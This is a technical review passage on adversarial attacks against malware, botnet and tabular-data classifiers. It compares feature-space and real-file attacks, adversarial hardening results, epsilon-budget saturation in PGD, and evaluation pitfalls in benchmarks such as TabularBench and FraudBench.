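FENCE, however, is itself a feature-space attack. It is meant to generate only examples that real traffic could produce, but Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that alters botnet traffic directly, so they couldn't test against one. The botnet result therefore shows only that training on impossible rows can protect a classifier against rows that obey the rules. The malware experiment was a harder test because it pitted the classifier against working programs.

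### Direction, size or shared features

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help only when they point in the same direction as realistic ones, are about as aggressive and change the same features. Their results give little support to the condition about aggressiveness. On Neris, aggressiveness was 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE, so FENCE moved the traffic four times as far. The gap on Virut was about as large. The researchers call these values similar because they differ by only about 0.4, but a fourfold difference in a ratio of distances is large, and PGD hardening gave perfect scores despite it.

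Direction fits the botnet results better, with cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. But the text case shows that a close match in direction doesn't guarantee full protection. Examples made by misspelling words and examples made by swapping in synonyms had a cosine similarity of 0.89 and nearly equal aggressiveness. Yet hardening a film-review classifier on the misspelled examples raised its robust accuracy against the synonym attack from 5.49% to only 9.34%, while hardening on the synonym examples raised it to 17.72%.

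The best explanation for the botnet result is that both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. FENCE left most other features unchanged, and PGD's other changes were small. A classifier that stopped relying on this feature would resist both attacks, however much each one changed the byte count. A researcher could test this directly by repeating the hardening without letting PGD change that feature, then checking whether the protection disappears.

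The malware case doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because PGD and AIMED differed in all three respects. The classifiers and their training also differed. The botnet classifier was a neural network trained on new PGD examples throughout, whereas the malware classifier was a forest that the researchers retrained once on a fixed set.

That forest was the only malware classifier in the study, and PGD never attacked it directly. An example that fools the substitute neural network may not fool the forest, so poor transfer between the two models could partly explain PGD's failure. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 did no better even though it needs no gradient and therefore no substitute network.

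The comparison with AIMED has a more serious limitation. The researchers both hardened and tested the forest with AIMED, so the 95.24% may partly reflect patterns specific to that attack, such as the 266 features it changed in every file. The malware experiment included no second real attack to test whether the protection extends beyond AIMED.

### What the attacker can't change

An older experiment on PDF malware suggests that how well this training protects against real attacks depends a good deal on the choice of features. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) used EvadeML as the real attack in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF, and uses a sandbox to check that the file still behaves maliciously.

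They ran it against four classifiers. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, read a document's structure. Each of their features records whether a certain path through the document's tree of objects is present, and SL2013 has thousands of these features while Hidost has hundreds. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which reads 135 features of the content and metadata, such as file size and keyword counts. One version uses the actual values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

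Their feature-space attack had no fixed budget. It put a price on distance instead, by looking for the features $x'$ that minimise

$$f(x') + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for maliciousness and $\lambda$ is the price. With yes-or-no features, the squared L2 distance is simply the number of changed features. The researchers attacked the malicious training files, added the results to the training data, retrained, and repeated this until the attack found nothing new or reached a set number of rounds. They did the same with EvadeML for comparison. Then they ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious PDFs and counted how many it failed to get past each classifier.

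| Classifier | No hardening | Hardened on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, actual values (content) | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes or no (content) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Hardening on feature changes worked completely for the version of PDFRate that uses actual feature values and closed most of the gap for the structural classifiers. This is much better than the null result on Windows malware. However, under a strict limit on false alarms, the classifiers hardened this way detected noticeably less unaltered malware.

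The remaining gap for the structural classifiers came largely from changes an attacker couldn't make. For example, a feature-space attack can remove the path to the script that does the damage in a PDF, which makes the file harmless. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. They found 8 conserved features out of 6,087 in SL2013, 7 out of 961 in Hidost and 4 out of 135 in PDFRate.

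The researchers then repeated the hardening but barred the attack from changing the conserved features. Robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Holding these features constant, less than 1% of the total, therefore removed most of the distance-based attack's weakness.

Choosing those features by intuition is risky, however. An expert might fix only the features related to JavaScript, the language of most malicious scripts in PDFs. This gave 100% for SL2013 but only 53% for Hidost, which is worse than fixing nothing. Tong and colleagues got their better results with an automated procedure for identifying conserved features, but they defined the idea only for yes-or-no features. The equivalent is less clear for a file size or byte count, which an attacker can usually raise but not always lower.

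### When hardening on a real attack is too narrow

Tong and colleagues also tested their hardened classifiers against real attacks not used in training, which the Windows malware experiment did not do. The classifiers hardened on EvadeML were 0% robust in most cases against MalGAN, an attack in which a neural network learns to add features that make malware look harmless. The classifiers hardened on feature changes, with conserved features fixed, remained 100% robust in every case. MalGAN outputs features rather than files, but the researchers count it as realistic because it only adds features, and an attacker can add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

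In another test, they replaced names such as "/JavaScript" with codes that PDF software understands but PDFRate's feature extractor misses. Against this attack, the robustness of the version with actual values fell to about 30% when it had been hardened on EvadeML, but was 100% when it had been hardened on feature changes.

This reverses the ranking from the Windows experiment, which seems reasonable because an attack on real files tries only the changes its designers thought of, while a feature-space attack can try any combination. Many combinations are impossible, but some may match a real attack that nobody has written yet. The 95.24% for AIMED could have been very different against a second attack on program files.

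Both kinds of hardening have been compared on Android apps against an attacker who adapts. In *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) inserted pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, which *REPLICANT* (2026) describes as the most established way to attack Android malware detectors. They looked for a universal perturbation, here a sequence of insertions that works on as many apps as possible.

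They hardened a neural network with two kinds of adversarial example, one made by changing up to 20 or 40 binary features directly and the other by inserting code into the apps. After each kind of hardening, they searched for a new sequence of insertions to use against the hardened classifier. In the results below, half of the malware in the final rounds of training was adversarial and half was unaltered.

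| Hardening | Unaltered malware detected | Evasion with 1 insertion | Evasion with 4 | Evasion with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 78.8% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Up to 20 features changed | 87.2% | 46.9% | 75.3% | 89.2% |
| Up to 40 features changed | 87.7% | 18.4% | 38.0% | 66.6% |
| Code insertions | 87.1% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 19.7% |

Both feature-space versions helped, and the larger budget helped considerably more. Code insertions worked much better than either and reduced detection by about the same amount.

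Which features change in the training examples probably matters more than how many. Hardening with a budget of 20 features left 46.9% of the malware able to evade detection after one insertion, compared with 1.6% for hardening on insertions. That budget should allow changes about as large as one insertion, since the most effective single insertions changed 18.5 features on average in a separate test on a simpler, linear classifier. The comparison is rough because the evasion rates come from a different classifier.

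A low evasion rate can also be misleading. When all the malware in the final rounds was adversarial, a budget of 40 features cut evasion to 3.6%, the lowest rate for ten insertions. But the classifier then detected only 34.7% of unaltered malware, so most attackers would not need an adversarial example.

The comparison still favours code insertions, because the attacker drew on the same collection of 1,395 code pieces as the defender. Labaca-Castro and colleagues acknowledge this and claim protection only against known transformations. Unlike Tong and colleagues, they didn't test the hardened classifiers against a different kind of real attack.

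### Unreal examples with realistic changes

Labaca-Castro and colleagues also hardened a Windows malware classifier and found a faster way to generate the training examples. Editing thousands of Windows programs takes a long time, and some edits break the program, so they edited a smaller number and recorded how often each feature changed. They then randomly altered the features of other malware with the same frequencies. Because they treated the features as independent, many of the resulting feature lists may not match any program.

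Even so, the success rate of the best four-step attack fell from 34.1% to 0.1%, while detection of unaltered malware fell from 92.1% to 83.6%. The experiment didn't compare this method with norm-bounded hardening, and the attacker again used the same set of edits as the defender. But it shows that unrealisable examples can be useful for training if they change the features that real edits affect.

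Erdemir and colleagues trained a Windows malware classifier in feature space without assuming knowledge of any particular attack, allowing larger changes to some features than to others. They then tested it on program files to which real attacks had added bytes. They describe the defence as highly effective against these attacks, and more effective than training with the same limit for every feature. This is the clearest evidence against generalising the random-forest result to all Windows malware. But added bytes affect few of the features, so their result may not extend to attacks that change a program's imports or code.

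Such side effects are part of the case for editing real files during hardening. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) points out that a valid edit to a program also changes features the attacker wasn't targeting, and argues that generating adversarial malware directly in the problem space would be an advantage. A feature-space attack doesn't produce these side effects unless someone has measured them first, as Labaca-Castro and colleagues did.

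### A better PGD score without better protection

In the most direct recent test, training on PGD examples again did not protect against attacks on real programs. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that is retrained every month to keep up with new malware. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. The researchers attacked it with PGD, which changed every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of the full range, and with MalGuise, which edits the program itself. MalGuise redirects function calls through added code containing instructions that have no effect, so the program behaves as before.

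Against the unhardened detector, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time. The most robust of the PGD-hardened versions reduced PGD's success rate at an epsilon of 8/255 to 12.1%. MalGuise's success rate against the six PGD-hardened versions ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%. Its success rate against the unhardened detector varied from month to month with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so these differences are too small to mean much. The PGD-hardened version with the lowest attack success rates also detected only 57.5% of unaltered malware, down from 70.3%.

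Hardening on MalGuise gave the reverse pattern. A version of the detector trained on recent malware altered by MalGuise cut that attack's success rate to 5.1% while still detecting 70.0% of unaltered malware, but PGD continued to succeed against it every time. Ranking the detectors by robust accuracy under PGD would have tied this version for last place with the original, even though it had the best balance between detection and resistance to the real attack.

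This experiment is a weak test of PGD hardening because MalGuise had little success even without it, which left little room for improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that the image network is insensitive to small local changes in the file. In their test against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time, so PGD hardening might have had a visible effect there. The researchers also attacked only malware that all nine versions of their detector recognised, which made the comparison fair but left out the files closest to evading detection.

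Li and colleagues cite two papers by Keane Lucas and others as showing that adversarial training makes raw-byte detectors more robust to three attacks on program files. These attacks change bytes that never run, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or move blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file. This supports adversarial training for malware detection in general, but not training on norm-bounded examples specifically.

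Success against one kind of attack is an uncertain guide to success against the other, so it makes sense to score them separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest for Android malware detectors that has one track in which the attacker changes up to 25, 50 or 100 features directly, and another for problem-space attacks, also with at most 100 changed features. To qualify on either track, a detector must raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless apps. The score is the share of adversarial malware it still detects, so a detector can't score well simply by missing most malware before the attack begins.

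## How can an epsilon threshold stop showing how strong an attack is?

Before hardening their Windows malware classifier, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD with several values of ε and measured the largest L2 distance between an adversarial example and its original. This maximum stopped growing after ε = 0.1, and it was much smaller than the largest distance AIMED reached by editing real files. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 would have made the reported budget 100 times as large without moving the farthest example any farther from its original.

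Epsilon saturates when raising it further no longer changes the distance an attack reaches or its reported score. Above that point, a larger epsilon does not indicate a stronger attack. Even below it, two attacks with the same epsilon may move their inputs by very different distances, as PGD and FENCE did on the Neris botnet.

### A boundary 0.06 away

Suppose a classifier gives each program the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and calls the program malicious if the score is above zero. The L2 distance from a program to the boundary is

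$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

For a program with a score of 0.3 and a weight vector $w$ of length 5, the distance to the boundary is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. The shortest way across the boundary is to move directly against $w$. Every attack in the table moves in this direction, and the attacks differ only in when they stop.

| Budget ε | Distance if the attack stops when the label changes | Distance if it spends its whole budget | Distance if it takes 100 steps of 0.001 | Does it evade the classifier? |
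|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.1 | Yes |

At each budget, all three attacks succeed or all three fail, so their success rates are identical. The difference in how far they move the sample matters when an attacker computes the change on a substitute model and applies it to the real detector. Suppose the detector's boundary lies in the same direction but 0.08 away. The attack that stops at 0.06 fails at every budget, while the other two succeed from ε = 0.1. If the boundary is 0.5 away, only the attack that uses its whole budget can succeed, and it needs ε = 1 or more.

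### Why the distance stops growing

Stopping as soon as the label changes is reasonable for some purposes. Dyrmishi and colleagues modified PGD to do this in the botnet experiment, and compared it to an earlier training method that doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Stopping early also loses nothing if the only question is whether an example within ε fools the model under attack. But the distance reached then depends on where the boundary is instead of on the budget. Biggio, Demontis and Melis, in *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd*, describe their version of PGD as a "maximum-confidence" attack. This kind of attack continues after the label changes, to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

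The number and size of the steps can also limit the distance. In Torchattacks, a library of attacks, PGD defaults to an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255. The steps add up to at most 20/255 per pixel, which is more than enough for the default budget. If a researcher raises ε to 64/255 and changes nothing else, the steps still add up to at most 20/255, or less if some go in opposite directions.

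The distance from the original may still grow, because this version of PGD starts from a random point by default. If that point is drawn uniformly from the larger ball, pixels start an average of 32/255 from their original values, which is farther than all ten steps could move them. Much of the extra distance is therefore random noise, and the attack searches no more thoroughly than before. So the distance reached can also overstate an attack's strength.

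The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, also has separate settings for the maximum perturbation, the step size and the number of steps. It has an option that picks epsilon at random and rescales the step to match, but someone who changes epsilon by hand has to think of the step size too. Scaling the step with epsilon removes this limit on distance, but it makes attacks that stop when the label changes overshoot the boundary by more as epsilon grows. If each step in the linear example is a tenth of ε, such an attack moves 0.06 at ε = 0.1, 0.1 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 10, even though the boundary is in the same place each time.

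Feature ranges also limit how far an attack can change an example. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual attack problem with both a distance budget and a requirement that every feature stay between 0 and 1, so raising an L∞ budget above 1 allows no additional changes. The L2 distance can't exceed the square root of the number of features, which is about 155.6 for the 24,222 features in the malware experiment. An attack could reach that distance only by moving every feature from one end of its range to the other. Some features can't move in the direction the gradient indicates, such as a binary feature that is already 0 when the gradient indicates a decrease.

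If an attack rounds features to legal values, the rounding may erase small steps. In the earlier flow example, one network connection is 0.001 on the scaled axis. If an attack takes steps of 0.0004 and rounds after each one, the connection count returns to its starting value every time, even over 100 steps. If it rounds only at the end, the same 100 steps add up to 0.04, or 40 connections. A binary feature always rounds back to its original value under an L∞ budget of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.49, but it can flip when the budget is just above 0.5. A researcher who tests only budgets up to 0.4 might wrongly conclude that the attack has reached its limit.

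An attack can also get stuck, even with a larger budget, when the classifier gives PGD a gradient that is zero or doesn't point toward an adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues describe attacks that end up in flat regions of the loss and find no adversarial example, even though one exists.

### When only the score stops changing

An attack's success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can stop rising even while the distance keeps growing. Suppose every malicious file is 0.06 from one detector's boundary and 0.6 from another's. At ε = 1, a good attack reduces both detectors to 0% robust accuracy, although the second requires a change ten times as large. At ε = 0.05, both have 100% robust accuracy. Only budgets between 0.06 and 0.6 show any difference. A near-perfect benchmark score for a malware model may therefore mean only that the budget was too small for any attack to have much effect.

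### What caused the plateau at 0.1?

Dyrmishi and colleagues don't explain why the distance stopped growing, and Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis repeats the observation without giving a cause. Neither text gives the norm, step size or stopping rule for the malware version of PGD. The released code should show all three, but any explanation based only on the published descriptions is an inference.

Early stopping seems the most likely cause. The researchers write that they "again" used PGD from the same library for malware, which could mean the version they had modified for botnets or just the same library. If they kept the modification, PGD would have stopped as soon as the substitute neural network classified a file as harmless, and a larger ε would make no difference as long as the step size stayed the same.

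This explanation doesn't require the examples to have moved exactly 0.1. In the table above, the attack that stops at the boundary also shows no change after ε = 0.1, though it moved only 0.06. The apparent start of a plateau depends partly on which budgets the researchers tried. An even simpler possibility is that the step size was 0.1 and one step changed the network's classification of every file, so every example stopped 0.1 from its original.

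A limit on total movement is a possible explanation, but it requires an unusually small step. The researchers kept the library's default of 100 steps, so a total of 0.1 would mean steps of 0.001. With steps of 0.01, the distance could have kept growing until ε = 1. Feature ranges are a poor explanation because a 0–1 scale allows far more movement than 0.1. Rounding is also unlikely, because PGD changed nearly all the features, and rounding would have undone such small changes to the binary ones.

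The reported aggressiveness gives a clue about the size of the changes. Only 141 of the 24,222 features were impossible to modify. Suppose all features ran from 0 to 1 and PGD moved each of the other 24,081 by 0.1. The L2 distance would be

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{24{,}081} \approx 15.5.$$

No two programs on this scale can be more than 155.6 apart, so the aggressiveness of every example would be at least about 0.1, but the reported average is 0.02. So either PGD moved most features by much less than 0.1, or the features had a different scale. The study describes the scaling of its botnet features but not of its malware features.

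An L2 budget of 0.1 would fit the numbers better. If PGD used all of it, an aggressiveness of 0.02 would put the nearest harmless program at a distance of roughly 5, equivalent to changing 25 binary features. That distance is plausible, though the calculation is rough because 0.02 is an average of ratios. AIMED altered 266 features in every file, so its changes would be far larger on the same scale. Flipping just 200 binary features produces a distance of about 14.

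The value 0.1 probably doesn't apply to malware in general. Dyrmishi later cautioned in *From Testing to Defenses* that the study used one model architecture and one set of features for each domain, so its findings may not carry over to others. A different substitute network would have a different boundary, so an attack that stops at the boundary would level off at a different distance.

The plateau also limits what we can conclude from the hardening results. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether a larger number of PGD examples would help, but raising epsilon alone would not have shown whether more distant examples would help. They would have needed a different step size or stopping rule. With MoEvA2, their genetic search, however, a larger threshold might have produced more distant examples, because they chose 0.1 as enough to produce adversarial examples and report no plateau.

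### Could such small changes affect a random forest?

PGD attacked the substitute neural network, not the random forest. Each tree in the forest compares one feature at a time with a threshold and sends the input left or right. If a feature is always 0 or 1 in the training data, the threshold is typically 0.5, so a change of 0.1 can't cross it. The altered file would go the same way as the original at every split on a binary feature in all 100 trees.

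An L2 budget of 0.1 is even more restrictive if the attack spreads it over many features. Divided evenly among 24,081 features, it changes each by about 0.0006. A change that small could send the file down a different branch only at splits on features with finer gradations, such as byte frequencies. Standardising the features wouldn't change this, because the two values of a binary feature would then be at least 2 apart, with the split threshold at least 1 from each.

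The neural network has no such thresholds, so tiny changes can add up. If each feature had a weight of 0.1 and moved in the right direction, 24,081 changes of 0.0006 would shift the score by about 1.4. PGD may therefore have fooled the network on every file without changing any of the forest's decisions on binary features.

Retraining the forest on these examples could also teach it rules that don't apply to real programs. Once some malicious training files have a value of 0.1 for a binary feature, a tree can isolate them with thresholds at 0.05 and 0.55. Every training file between those thresholds is malicious, so the rule makes no errors in training. But no real program has a value there, so the rule doesn't help against AIMED. This would be consistent with PGD hardening leaving accuracy on unaltered files unchanged. The explanation is still a guess, but a researcher could easily check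 it by listing the thresholds in the retrained forest.

### How to tell whether an attack has saturated

Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough to evaluate a defence, because people tuned those settings against earlier defences. Pintor and colleagues mention two defences that their developers tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. They also report that later work found flaws in the evaluations of 13 defences published after guidelines for avoiding such mistakes existed.

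The most direct check is to record the distance reached for every input, separately for successful and failed attacks. For example, an attack with ε = 1 might fail on ten files. If it moved all ten by the full 1, it used its whole budget without evading the classifier. If it moved them by only 0.1, it ran out of steps or got stuck, and the classifier may be much weaker than its score suggests.

The median and other percentiles are more useful here than the mean or maximum, because one unusual file can dominate either. Dyrmishi's thesis confirms that the misplaced standard deviation of 629.34 belongs to AIMED, so a few files must account for much of its average aggressiveness. Comparing the maximum L2 distances of PGD and AIMED likewise describes only the most extreme example from each attack.

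Some software makes these distances harder to interpret. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of LowProFool, an attack for tabular data, returns the original row whenever the attack fails. Each failure then has a distance of zero, however far the attack moved the row. If an average includes these zeros, the attack's changes look smaller the more often it fails.

Plotting success rate against epsilon gives a security evaluation curve, which can be flat in places even when the attack works perfectly. If 90 of 100 files are less than 0.1 from the boundary and the other 10 are 2 away, a perfect attack has a success rate of 90% at every budget from 0.1 to just under 2. Measuring how far the attack moves the files can distinguish this case from a faulty attack, because a perfect attack that uses its full budget would move the remaining ten files farther as epsilon rises.

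If an attack's success rate falls as epsilon grows, either the attack has a fault or the test involves randomness. The larger ball contains every point in the smaller one, so a perfect attack can't do worse with a larger epsilon. Pintor and colleagues found one possible cause in the PGD code of four popular libraries, including Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The versions they examined returned the last point the attack reached, even if that point no longer fooled the classifier and an earlier one had. They recommend keeping the best point the attack finds.

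Researchers can instead drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest successful change to each input. Carlini and colleagues give the average or median of these distances as an alternative measure of robustness. In the linear example this distance is 0.06, which no success rate at a single epsilon would show. The median is more useful than the average when an attack fails on some inputs. If it fails on 20 of 100 files, their smallest distances are unknown, but the researcher can still find the median by counting them as larger than all the others. The average over all 100 can't be calculated, and the average over the 80 successes leaves out the most robust files.

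Pintor and colleagues also recommend a test with no limit on epsilon. The attack may then change an input into anything, including an ordinary example of another class, so some change must produce a wrong answer. If the attack still fails, its search is at fault. In the linear example, an attack with 100 steps of 0.0005 would fail this test because it can travel only 0.05. With steps of 0.001 it would pass, though it still couldn't travel more than 0.1. Testing many inputs helps reveal this limit, since some are likely to be farther from the boundary.

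Pintor and colleagues detect attacks that run out of steps by measuring how much of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps. They treat 1% or more as a sign that the attack hasn't finished. In the linear example with ε = 1 and 100 steps of 0.001, the score falls by the same amount at every step, so the last 10 steps account for about 10% of the improvement and the check flags the attack as unfinished. If the attack had reached the boundary after 60 steps and stayed there, the last 10 would have contributed nothing. The check can therefore distinguish the two kinds of plateau in the table.

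Another of their checks counts the examples that fool a substitute model but not the real target. In the malware experiment, this would mean running the PGD examples through the original forest before any retraining. If many failed to fool it, that would support the suspicion that the changes were too small to cross the trees' thresholds. Pintor and colleagues tried their checks on one Windows and one Android malware detector, as well as on images and audio. They stress that an attack that passes every check may still be weaker than one nobody has tried.

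A researcher could find the cause of the 0.1 plateau with only a few more runs. They could first set ε to 1, turn off any early stopping and see whether the distance grows. If it doesn't, they could raise the step size. If that doesn't help either, the remaining possible causes would be feature ranges, rounding or a useless gradient. Changing one setting at a time would show which one was responsible.

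None of these runs would put PGD and AIMED on a common epsilon scale, because AIMED has no epsilon. Dyrmishi and colleagues limited AIMED to 10 edits per file, as in its original tests, because more edits tended to break the programs. A single edit can change hundreds of features or very few, so it would mean little to say that one attack had a larger budget than the other. The two can be compared by the distances they reached or by their success against the same classifier.

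## What do tabular benchmarks conclude from a fixed L2 budget?

A fixed budget lets researchers attack hundreds of classifiers in the same way and rank them. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) did this for more than 200 neural networks for tabular data, allowing an L2 distance of up to 0.5 whether the table had 28 features or 24,222. The benchmark accepts only adversarial examples that obey written rules, so it avoids the most obvious weakness of plain PGD. But some of its scores may depend more on the budget, the length of the search or the scoring than on the classifiers.

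### One budget for five tables

The five network designs are TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. On unaltered rows they perform about as well as XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only one class in each table, such as malware, phishing addresses or defaulted loans, so robust accuracy here covers only that class.

The ranges below cover the five designs with standard training, which means no adversarial examples and no synthetic rows.

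| Table | Features | Rules | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Budget as a share of the largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring (LCLD) | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0–53.6% | 9.4% |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% | 6.3% |
| Intensive-care survival (WiDS) | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–63.8% | 3.7% |
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0–95.3% | 1.8% |
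| Windows malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93–99% | 93–97% | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 0.5 lets one numerical feature move by half its range. If loans ran from 0 to 40,000 dollars, an applicant could ask for 20,000 more or less. Spread evenly, the same budget would move each of the 28 credit features by about 0.09 but each malware feature by only 0.003. A small share per feature doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since one of the botnet networks fell to 0%.

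### A gradient attack followed by a genetic search

The benchmark's attack, CAA, comes from a companion paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). CAA combines CAPGD, a fast gradient attack, with MOEVA, the kind of genetic search that Dyrmishi and colleagues ran on malware features.

CAPGD is a version of PGD for tables with rules. It turns each rule $\omega_i$ into a penalty, which is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row gets farther from obeying it. The attack then tries to raise

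$$\ell(h(x), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $h$ the classifier and $y$ the correct label. It works as follows.

1. Start from the original row, and separately from a random point in the epsilon ball.
2. Move in the direction that raises this quantity, carrying over part of the previous move, and project the row back into the ball.
3. Repair any feature that a rule defines exactly. In the network-flow example, this would recalculate the total bytes.
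4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled.

The attack's first step has size 2ε, so the attack can cover a larger budget without anyone adjusting the step size by hand. TabularBench runs it for ten iterations.

MOEVA needs no gradient. It selects altered rows that best combine low classifier confidence in the correct label, a small distance and few broken rules. By default it runs for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each. CAA uses it only on rows where CAPGD has failed, which saves a lot of time. Against TabTransformer on phishing addresses, CAA took 17 seconds, compared with 75 for MOEVA alone.

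Accuracy under attack can vary greatly with the choice of attack, even when the L2 budget stays at 0.5. CPGD, an older gradient attack that also penalises broken rules, left RLN's accuracy on credit scoring unchanged at 68.3%, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2% and CAA to 0%. On botnet traffic, CAPGD never succeeded, but MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0%.

### Are the malware classifiers completely robust?

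Simonetto and colleagues call all their malware models "completely robust", with or without adversarial training. CAA never fooled VIME or STG, and it lowered the accuracy of the other three networks by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Every malware score is a whole percentage, which suggests that they tested about 100 files, so one point may represent a single file.

The benchmark paper doesn't state how the malware features were scaled for the attack. Many of them describe which libraries and functions a program imports. If these import features are binary, a budget of 0.5 is too small to add even one import, on either a 0–1 or a standardised scale. CAA could then change only features that can vary by smaller amounts, such as byte frequencies, and the high scores would partly reflect the budget.

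The search may also have been too short. MOEVA had 100 generations to explore 24,222 features, and most of those features appear in every rule. Alternatively, the networks may be hard to fool. AIMED's success against a random forest trained on the same collection of files doesn't settle whether they are, because a forest and a neural network can have different weaknesses. Running AIMED against these five networks would be a much better test.

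An easier test would raise the budget and lengthen the search together. The largest budget in TabularBench's later runs was 5, which allows 25 binary changes on a 0–1 scale, but the conclusion of complete robustness is based on the runs at 0.5. Because of that conclusion, Simonetto and colleagues left malware out of their experiments on training with synthetic data.

### More distance or more searching

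A classifier can appear robust only because the attack's search was too short, as RLN did on botnet traffic. RLN kept an accuracy of 94.0% under CAA's default settings. Simonetto and colleagues found that varying the budget made little difference and that adding gradient iterations made none. But doubling MOEVA's search to 200 generations cut RLN's accuracy to below 40%, and 1,000 generations cut it to zero. Changing epsilon had little effect because the search was too short to use the distance already allowed. TabTransformer and STG stayed robust even under the longer searches, so their scores are more reliable.

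On phishing addresses, robust accuracy depended heavily on the budget. TabularBench repeated the attack on hardened networks with budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5. A TabNet hardened by adversarial training alone had a robust accuracy of 91.8% at the default budget of 0.5 and 0% at 5. Among the TabNets also trained on synthetic rows, the best stayed above 40% at 5.

It isn't clear which budget gives the more realistic answer. If the 63 features run from 0 to 1, the L2 distance between any two addresses is at most about 7.9, so a budget of 5 lets an attacker change much of the row. A phisher can make some of those changes because they choose the address. But the features also include the site's page rank and whether Google has indexed it, which a phisher can't set directly.

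### How the scoring changes the result

Suppose a network correctly labels 100 fraudulent rows. An attack that ignores the rules for valid data fools it on 90 of them, but only 2 of those 90 altered rows are valid. Robust accuracy is 10% if invalid examples count as successful attacks and 98% if they count as failures. Suppose also that an attack that follows the rules from the start could fool the network on 60 rows. The true robust accuracy is then 40%, so the first method understates robustness and the second overstates it.

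TabularBench counts adversarial examples that break the dataset's rules as failures and restores the original row. This is reasonable for CAA, which tries to obey the rules, but it can make an attack that ignores them look harmless. On credit scoring, RLN's accuracy was 68.3% both with no attack and under an unconstrained attack, but 0% under CAA. The unconstrained attack may have fooled the network, but any examples that did so failed the validity check.

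The benchmark's results support the claim that a ranking based on unconstrained attacks can be badly wrong, though it sometimes isn't. Simonetto and colleagues go further and report that, under standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks has no relation to robustness to constrained ones. For credit scoring, the correlation across networks was only 0.15, but the unconstrained scores there are almost identical to accuracy on unaltered rows, so the result mainly shows that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict robustness. On the intensive-care data the correlation was 0.62, which suggests some relation. With adversarial training, the two correlations were 0.76 and 0.91.

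Robust accuracy on a single class can also be misleading, because a network that labels everything as phishing gets a perfect score on phishing. Some networks trained with synthetic intensive-care data scored 100% by predicting that every patient would die. The main results exclude such collapsed models but still include less extreme cases. The hardened TabNet that scored 91.8% on phishing labelled only 70% of all addresses correctly, because it flagged many legitimate ones. One STG network had a robust accuracy of 98.3% on botnet traffic, but only 1.3% of the connections it flagged came from a botnet.

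### Building the rules into the attack

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the treatment of rules matters by varying that treatment while keeping the model, data and budget the same. It used Lending Club loans (the source of the LCLD table) and three payment datasets. The main attack against a small neural network was CAPGD with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1, mostly on standardised features.

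One version of the attack ignored the rules. A second used the same examples but removed the invalid ones afterwards. Other versions repaired the row after every step, with or without holding constant the features that an attacker can't control, such as credit-bureau records.

The table gives the average number of valid successes over three runs. It also gives PR-AUC, which is higher when the network is better at ranking rare cases of fraud or default above ordinary ones.

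| Treatment of the rules | Loans: valid successes | Loans: PR-AUC | Online payments: valid successes | Online payments: PR-AUC | Simulated card payments: valid successes | Simulated card payments: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 |
| Ignored | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Invalid rows removed afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 |
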